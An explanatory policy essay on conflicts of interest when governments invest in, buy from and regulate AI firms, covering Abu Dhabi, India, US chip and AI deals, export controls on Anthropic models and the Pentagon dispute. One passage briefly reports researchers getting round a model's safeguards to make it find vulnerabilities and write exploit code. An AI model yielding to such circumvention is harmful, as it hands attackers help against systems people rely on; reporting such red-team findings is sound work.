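# Conflicts of interest when states are investor, customer and regulator of AI firms

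## How a state can be investor, customer and regulator of the same firm

A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty to judge a matter also stands to gain or lose by the judgment. Governments can face this conflict with companies, since a government may own shares in a firm, buy its products, and decide what it may sell. A government that does two or more of these things with the same firm has a role conflict. Such conflicts are much older than computers. Governments have run power stations while regulating their smoke, and have bought military aircraft from manufacturers whose airliners they certify as safe.

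AI is a recent addition to the industries in which a state can hold several of these roles. A few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Two of the best known, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are American. By the summer of 2026 the US government had bought from such companies, held back some of their products and discussed owning part of one. Combining these roles matters for safety if it changes the strictness of oversight, meaning how readily a regulator sets demanding rules, inspects, delays or blocks products, and penalises violations.

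### Four roles

A state becomes an investor when it takes an equity stake, meaning shares in a company, with or without votes. It may hold the shares itself or through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. It becomes a customer through procurement, when it buys goods and services and sets terms for suppliers. As a regulator it makes and enforces rules. For AI these include export controls, which legally restrict sending a technology abroad without a government licence. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) uses the same three roles to describe how the Chinese state deals with private AI companies.

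A state that is investor, customer and regulator usually has a fourth role as the industry's promoter. Governments that invest in an industry or buy from it mostly want it to grow, and they support it with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap computing. The national policies surveyed in the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) had largely reinforced the idea that AI deserves such strategies and spending. The role of promoter is easy to overlook because it requires no contract or shareholding, but a ministry with a growth target has a reason to be lenient with an industry even if it owns no part of it.

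A single deal can give a state several roles. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) describes the Pentagon's agreement with the American rare-earths company MP Materials, which combined $400 million of preferred shares and a warrant with a ten-year price floor, a commitment to support purchases of new magnet output, and a $150 million loan. Iqbal warns against treating "the state" as one actor, since a commerce ministry, a defence department, a competition authority and a sovereign fund may have quite different mandates. The conflict is most serious where one person or office has authority over two of the roles.

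Six governments combined the roles in these ways in late 2026:

| Country | Investor | Customer | Regulator | Promoter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, on Iqbal's figures; early talks about 5% of OpenAI | Federal agencies, above all the Pentagon | Export controls, requests to delay releases | Chip subsidies |
| China | Minority stakes in private AI firms, as Cheng and Lim found | Central and local government | Central rules, flexible local enforcement | Subsidies, tax breaks, "national champion" status |
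| UAE | MGX, with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Plans to run much of government on AI | Abu Dhabi's AI council | The same council |
| United Kingdom | A Sovereign AI Unit for British firms | Government departments | Existing sector regulators; no general AI statute | Data centres as critical national infrastructure |
| France | Bpifrance, the public investment bank, in the developer Mistral | Armed forces ministry | Shared with the EU | Public investment programme |
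| India | Expected 1–2% of Sarvam AI | National identity authority, state governments | Electronics and IT ministry | IndiaAI Mission |

### Abu Dhabi and Sarvam AI

Abu Dhabi has the most concentrated arrangement of the six, because one man holds the roles. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the emirate's deputy ruler and the UAE's national security adviser. He also chairs MGX, a technology investor that the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI conglomerate G42 founded in 2024. MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Its part in OpenAI's spring 2026 funding round was its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office has reported him chairing the boards of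 two more state investors, ADQ and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority.

Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Since January 2024 the council has been "regulating, implementing, and developing policies" on AI, according to *UAE President issues AI council resolution*. It also promotes the industry. The UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the council announced the creation of MGX. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) lists G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and two G42 directors, Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Jassem Al Zaabi, as council members. Four of the seven directors named in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* belong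 to the council.

The state's role as customer is growing quickly. G42 plans to put AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, into government services, and Abu Dhabi wants the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. A separate federal council has a different chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed. The federal government plans to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*.

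How much conflict this overlap creates depends on the firm. Abu Dhabi does not decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic may release a model in the United States, so the overlap mainly affects G42 at home. The evidence consists of appointments and official announcements, which show who holds which seat but not how the council treats G42 when the company's interests conflict with the rules.

India is approaching a similar overlap through a ministry, with far less money. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, builds language and speech models for Indian languages. The IndiaAI Mission, the national programme for domestic AI, covers up to 40% of selected companies' costs for GPUs, the chips used to train models. In return, the government was expected to receive 1–2% of Sarvam, according to The Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam*. At the company's reported valuation of about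 $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15–30 million. The government paid no cash for it. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, Sarvam issued compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must later turn into shares, and its co-founder Pratyush Kumar described the scheme as compute for equity.

The government is also a customer. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts official support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, about 2.5 billion rupees. It also describes the company's work on voice services, fraud alerts and support for ten languages for the authority behind Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The electronics and IT ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, oversees the identity authority and writes India's rules for online platforms. When the ministry was considering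 stakes of 2–4% in subsidised start-ups, investors were already raising the conflict of interest, according to *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks the size of the Sarvam stake matters less than the principle that public computing can earn public equity. That seems right, because an official is unlikely to bend a rule for $20 million, but a ministry that has chosen a national champion, paid for its chips and put it into the identity system has other reasons to want it to succeed.

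### Five ways the roles can change oversight

The most obvious conflict comes from the state's financial stake in the firm. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes such stakes, argues that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the valuation of a company its government backs. The likely result is forbearance, a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule it could enforce, which leaves few traces because the regulator takes no action. Iqbal asks whether agencies might instead become more aggressive, since public ownership raises the standard of accountability.

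A government can depend on an AI firm without owning shares in it. If a ministry does its casework with one company's model, an order to withdraw the model also stops the ministry's work. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company suspended access for all users. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) uses the episode to show how exposed businesses are to a sudden official decision. A government that had moved half its services to AI agents would be just as exposed to its own decisions. The faster it could switch to another supplier, the less this would deter its regulators.

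A government can also use regulatory power to win contract terms. According to the Cato Institute, when Anthropic refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands, the government could simply have cancelled the contract. Instead it designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence or federal work as a security danger. On this account, the stricter oversight served the government's bargaining position as a buyer and had little to do with any danger in the product. When a customer objects to a supplier's own safety limits, this kind of pressure makes the product less safe.

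A state that owns part of a firm may favour it over its rivals. Huddleston and DeHaven, who both work at Cato, argue that a stake gives government a direct interest in the market share of particular firms, so competitors start to doubt whether rules and contracts rest on objective standards. They oppose state ownership and argue from incentives, with the car industry as their historical case. But Kalash, who would accept small stakes without votes, also warns that a part-owner may be less willing to investigate a firm, impose liability rules or challenge anti-competitive conduct. Detecting such favouritism requires comparing companies, because a government could be strict with the industry in general but lenient with one firm, and an average across firms would hide this. A public fund with equal shares in every leading developer would have no reason to prefer one of them, but it would still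 have a reason to protect them all.

Ownership can also improve oversight by giving the state better information and more control. A director may hear of a problem long before an inspector does, and a shareholder with enough votes can stop a product without waiting for a new law. Cheng and Lim found that the Chinese state, usually with a minority stake, influences firms' strategic decisions through board seats and preferred shares while founders run daily business. A cautious government gives up the rights that provide these benefits. The American holding in Intel carries no board seat and no special information rights, as Iqbal notes, and the government has agreed generally to vote with Intel's board. A passive stake reduces the temptation to meddle, but it gives the public no new information about the company. A regulator can obtain information by legal order even if the state owns no shares.

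### What a 5% stake in OpenAI would put at risk

OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI (2026) put its valuation at $852 billion when it closed a funding round on 31 March, so the government's financial interest would have been worth $42.6 billion. If a regulator held back a new model for further safety tests and investors marked the company down by 2% as a result, its valuation would fall by about $17 billion and the government's stake would lose about $0.85 billion (0.05 × 0.02 × $852 billion).

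The 2% fall is an assumption, and probably a high one for a short delay. $17 billion is about four months of revenue at OpenAI's annual rate of $50 billion at the end of November (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). A few weeks' wait would cost that much only if investors took it as a sign of harsher treatment to come. The valuation ordinarily swings by far more than 2%. In October OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). At that price the stake would have been worth $70 billion, and a 2% fall would have cost the public $1.4 billion. By early December the company had cut its target valuation and still not completed the round.

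Corporate tax is a reason to doubt that losing $0.85 billion on the stake would sway anyone. The government already takes 21% of taxable profits in federal tax, or $21 of every $100. A 5% stake gives it a claim on 5% of the remaining $79, which is $3.95, so its share of profits rises from 21% to just under 25%. If OpenAI's future profits are worth $852 billion after tax, they are worth about $1,078 billion before tax, and the government's 21% is worth about $226 billion, more than five times the stake. A 2% fall in value would cost the Treasury about $4.5 billion in future tax, compared with $0.85 billion on the stake. If a fiscal interest of that size were enough to soften regulators, they would already be lenient towards every large company in the country.

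The tax claim is worth much less than this sum suggests, though, when a firm makes no profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), and Forlini relays a forecast that it would burn $45 billion in cash over 2026. A company with losses owes no tax on profits, and US law lets it set past losses against much of its later income. The $226 billion is a guess about distant years, whereas shares already have a market value.

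Shares also differ from tax because they expose public money to the fortunes of one firm. If OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic, the Treasury can tax Anthropic's profits instead, so tax gives officials little reason to care which company wins. Shares may also carry voting rights. Once the firm is listed on a stock exchange, its share price moves daily, and journalists and opposition politicians can report each fall as a loss to taxpayers. (OpenAI plans to list in 2027; until then its price changes mostly when it raises money.) A minister who announced the stake as a success would care more about a $0.85 billion fall in its value than about a larger loss of tax that nobody will ever calculate. The pressure on a regulator is therefore mainly political, and it depends on whether that minister has any say over the regulator.

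### How to tell whether oversight has softened

Rules, inspections, penalties and approval decisions all provide evidence of how strict a regulator is. Rules differ in whether they are binding and how many exemptions they contain. Inspections differ in how often they happen, whether the firm is warned, and what inspectors may see. For penalties, the useful figures are the share of known violations that lead to one and its size relative to the legal maximum. For approvals, they are how long products wait and how often the regulator refuses them outright.

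Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports two American examples of delay from mid-2026. OpenAI postponed the full public launch of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the two Anthropic models stayed offline worldwide for most of June. The government owned no part of either company at the time, so these cases are a useful baseline if it ever does. They show that officials were willing to hold products back, but not whether safety was the motive.

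All of these measures can mislead. A year without fines may mean that the firm obeyed the rules or that nobody checked, and a long wait for approval may reflect care or a shortage of staff. A lenient outcome therefore does not prove a conflict of interest, because the product may be low-risk, the law weak, the regulator poor, or the government opposed to regulation on principle. Cheng and Lim describe local governments in China that rely on financial incentives and selective oversight to bring AI firms into line with national priorities. That leniency could come entirely from the wish to promote the industry, and it might be the same if the state had never bought a share.

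One way to check whether a state's stake in a firm affects how it regulates that firm is to compare the regulator's treatment of the firm with its treatment of similar firms that have no state backing, or to compare its treatment of the same firm before and after the government buys in. These comparisons can still mislead, because governments tend to buy into companies that they consider strategic or that are about to fail, and regulators might treat such companies gently anyway. The most convincing evidence is usually a document showing that a superior overruled an inspector's recommendation and gave a written reason that mentions the shares or the contract.

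## The United States takes a financial share: Intel, Nvidia and OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government agreed to become a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and to take a cut of two other chipmakers' sales to China. By the following summer officials were discussing shares in AI laboratories as well, in the same weeks in which they were deciding when those laboratories could release their models. The financial dealings and the regulatory decisions ran in this order:

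| Date | Shares and payments | Decisions as regulator |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 9.9% of Intel; 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's China chip revenue | Export licences for Nvidia and AMD |
| April 2026 | OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund | |
| 2 June 2026 | | Order on early access to frontier models |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump confirms talks about public stakes in AI firms | |
| 12 June 2026 | | Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
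| 26 June 2026 | | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at official request |
| 30 June 2026 | | Controls on the Claude models end |
| 2 July 2026 | Reports that OpenAI has discussed giving up 5% | |
| 9 July 2026 | | General release of GPT-5.6 |
| October 2026 | | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Intel: shares for subsidies already awarded

Intel designs processors and, unlike most of its American rivals, also manufactures them. It had won grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. On 22 August 2025, Intel and the Trump administration announced that the government would take almost a tenth of the company in exchange for money it had already awarded. Intel put the investment at $8.9 billion. The government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, according to Xinhua's *Intel, Trump administration reach agreement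 on stake investment* (2025). It would pay with $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and with $3.2 billion from another federal award.

Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign earlier that month, then asked him for 10% of the company at a White House meeting. Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up handing over $10 billion, Trump told reporters, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). By this account, the president used his power over a company to obtain its shares, whereas the usual worry is that owning shares will influence how officials use their power. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) makes a related point about the AI laboratories, arguing that a company that depends on federal contracts, antitrust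 decisions and other approvals cannot negotiate with the government on ordinary market terms, even if the deal is voluntary.

Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by early July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. That would make the government's $8.9 billion investment worth a little over $40 billion, about as much as 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation. The stake is passive, so officials cannot use it to run Intel, but they can still affect its value through export rules, tariffs and federal orders for chips. The gain itself is not evidence of favouritism, since chip stocks rose broadly over the same period.

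The administration had taken stakes in more than 20 companies by June 2026 without a clear government-wide law to authorise them, as Huddleston and DeHaven note. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other quantum computing companies $2.013 billion in grants in return for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

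### Nvidia and AMD: a fee on each approved sale

Nvidia and AMD design the chips that AI companies use to train and run models. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced ones to China because they could strengthen its armed forces and AI industry. In August 2025, both companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their China chip revenue in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. The government therefore collected $150 million on each $1 billion of chips it approved for sale, and nothing if it refused a licence. This rewards approval more directly than share ownership does, because a regulator that owns shares gains from leniency only if the share price rises, and many other things affect that price.

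It is hard to say that the money bought the change of policy, because the government changed course before anyone reported a payment. It had blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but in July, several weeks before those reports, it told the company that it would grant licences. Officials argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese buyers dependent on American technology. However, the licences themselves came only with the payment. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and raised the government's share to 25%. This does not prove that officials sold their permission, but when a government earns more by licensing more sales, the usual reason to trust its judgment about military risk no longer applies.

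The payments are also legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, which let the government collect its share as the chips passed through the country from factories in Taiwan. The companies best placed to challenge the original arrangement in court had agreed to it, and they had little reason to sue because they might have lost their licences if they won.

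### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration began with a hands-off policy on AI. In January 2025, Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The policy changed partly because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that criminals or hostile states could use it to break into sensitive systems.

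In late May 2026 the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House dropped the plan after a few last-minute calls. Trump signed a version on 2 June. Officials had cut the government's pre-release access to a model from 90 days to 30. The law firm Jones Walker takes the cut as a sign that officials saw the review more as a burden on competitiveness than as a safeguard.

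The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires several departments to write a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and may help officials pick those partners. Under section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

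The NSA is part of the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), and the Pentagon buys AI models. Trump's executive order on AI therefore lets part of a major customer decide which of its suppliers' products need special handling. The Commerce Department, where the government's civilian testers of AI models work, has only a consulting role. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, one of the experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, expects companies to be unsure which agency to work with.

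### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country, so the directive affected a service sold to Americans. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

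The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried on the same task, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. If it is right, the directive removed two models over an ability that Anthropic's competitors were also selling.

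The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models, assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, and provide computing power for government testing. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

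Meanwhile, as OpenAI prepared to release its next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked the company to offer it at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. No US administration had ever asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised against even a limited launch until other agencies had signed off, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*.

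OpenAI began a restricted preview on 26 June. It gave officials the names of proposed customers and received their feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company publicly objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" but presented it as the quickest path to a wide release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

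### How a voluntary order came to work as a gate

The White House denied that it had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. This was correct about the June order, but section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce Department had just used to take a rival's product off the market within hours.

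OpenAI therefore received its request two weeks after seeing what an order could do. It described its cooperation as voluntary, and no agency compelled it. But if a company had refused, officials could have issued a directive the same day. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab has described the result as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, has called it an "informal" one. A company that disagrees with a decision against it has no published criteria to cite and no appeal process, and the June order creates no rights enforceable in court.

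Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the 30 days run only until a model is released to trusted partners, who may keep their privileged access indefinitely. Much of the press described the period as a wait before release to the public. If the industry accepts the procedure, the government could have a say over a model's general release for as long as officials think it isn't ready.

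Jones Walker argues that the order is too weak because it lacks "the ability to say no", the power that separates oversight from observation. This is compatible with Iwry's complaint, since the order sets out a procedure but no power to refuse, while export law gives the government that power without a procedure. Anthropic, which had been subject to that power, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with transparent and fair rules.

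One defence of the government's conduct is that the models could be dangerous. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that all models that capable would be treated the same way. If a model can help attackers break into hospitals or banks, a 13-day delay is a small harm by comparison, and Congress had not passed a law setting out a better procedure. Kit Conklin, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, prefers a voluntary process that gives companies confidentiality over broad licensing, because it lets the government learn about risks without losing ground to China. His argument depends on the process staying voluntary.

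### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary process. They met the deadline but did not publish the resulting framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House took a wider group, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, through the framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not, according to The Next Web.

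Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of the framework's contents. It covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model is kept in secure facilities, logs record who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access. Various administration officials conduct the review, with no single agency in charge.

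Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, complain that a few dominant firms are shaping rules that others cannot read. The framework excludes open-weight models from review, but some of their makers fear that customers will prefer closed products that look government-approved. The exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led framework, objected that the national security apparatus was the wrong place for it.

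On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity signed alongside Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, and there are good reasons for that. Publishing a test of hacking ability would show attackers what the NSA looks for and let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't apply to who conducts a review, how long it can last or what happens when officials are dissatisfied.

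If the government bought a stake in OpenAI, the secrecy would also make a conflict of interest harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare how officials treat rival laboratories without knowing the standard applied to each.

### The offer of 5% and the alternatives

Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, more than a year before officials held back GPT-5.6. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households, as Deutscher describes. On 5 June Trump confirmed that his administration was considering ways for the public to own "pieces" of AI companies. On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving up a 5% stake. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same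 share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth.

Altman argues that a few companies may soon capture an enormous amount of value, and that the public should have a claim on it before private shareholders take it all. Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, and equal stakes in every laboratory would avoid favouring any one of them. But Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, and a fund with shares only in OpenAI would not have that advantage. Altman has also written that elected representatives must make the rules, and in the same week he proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards. Axios suggests that such a forum could let the government invest while regulating less heavily.

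Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to control the companies as well as share their profits. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in voting shares. Public representatives on their boards would block decisions they considered harmful. If frontier AI is as dangerous as its makers often warn, this power is a serious reason to prefer voting shares to a passive stake. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, expects full nationalisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

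The bill would make the public's dividend depend on the rapid growth of the companies that the public directors are supposed to restrain. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says that it could pay every American $1,000 a year, which comes to about $340 billion, or nearly 5% of the fund. A 2% fall in share prices would cost the fund $140 billion, while the same fall would take less than $1 billion off the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI alone. The bill also faces a constitutional objection from Ilya Somin, a legal scholar at the Cato Institute, who argues that taking half of a company's stock without compensation is confiscation under the Fifth Amendment, whatever the law calls it.

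Cato argues that Washington should own nothing in the AI industry. Huddleston and DeHaven object that the government would be regulator, shareholder and policymaker at once. They add that nobody in 1996 could have picked the internet companies that would dominate thirty years later, and that a government holding shares in the favourites would have had a reason to protect them from better newcomers. They also want Congress to limit existing powers so that agencies cannot use export controls, procurement or informal pressure to pick winners. This is the stronger part of their case, since the government stopped Fable 5 without owning shares in any relevant company.

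Others would tax the companies. "JUST. TAX. THEM.", Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, wrote on X. Axios lists a levy on pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the units of text that models process and companies sell. A tax can raise public money from every firm on the same terms without the government owning shares in any of them. A levy on profits would raise little from companies that make losses, as OpenAI does. A token tax would raise money at once, though users would probably pay much of it. It would also give the Treasury a small interest in promoting AI, since revenue would rise with use.

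The Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act, but a transfer of shares from the AI laboratories would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI's structure is another obstacle, because a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and legally controls it. Any deal would have to settle what voting rights the new shares carry and who manages them. By early December 2026, neither the government nor any AI laboratory had announced an agreement on a stake.

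### Whether money changed any decision about AI models

OpenAI had been discussing equity with the administration for more than a year, but its offer did not stop officials from holding back GPT-5.6. Officials treated Anthropic more harshly. It lost two models worldwide under a legal order, while OpenAI negotiated a short restricted launch. Favouritism is one possible explanation for the difference, but there are others. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale when officials received the Amazon report, whereas OpenAI could still agree to delay its launch. OpenAI had also been working with the White House on its release since before the Anthropic order. And Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use, which gave some officials a grievance unrelated to equity.

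Altman raised the idea of a government stake in OpenAI with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent, and he discussed the release of GPT-5.6 with Lutnick and Bessent. Lutnick's department runs the CHIPS Act programme that paid for the Intel shares, issues export licences, imposed the controls on Anthropic and houses CAISI. The June order put Bessent's department and two others in charge of writing the review framework. If the government acquired part of OpenAI, the officials who wanted the investment to succeed would also decide when OpenAI's products can go on sale.

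The prospect of a deal could also influence officials before any shares change hands. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the laboratories may be seeking insurance against regulation and other threats. Altman's first approach came long before the government held back any model, so escaping that kind of control cannot have been his original motive, though it could have become a reason to continue.

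In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation began that summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

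OpenAI's offer did not keep it out of the investigation, and the commission had no part in the reported talks about shares. This is some evidence that an agency outside a deal will still act against a firm seeking one. It is weaker evidence that the commission is independent of the White House, because Trump had dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025 and nobody has reported that the White House wanted the probe to stop.

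## The Pentagon as customer: the dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, more than three months before officials took Fable 5 off the market, the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused. The government then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

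### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work.

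The policy governing the Pentagon's use of Claude was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

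In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The surveillance argument explains why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him, since it would still permit anything that Congress had not yet forbidden.

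### From a deadline to a designation

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Hegseth was therefore treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

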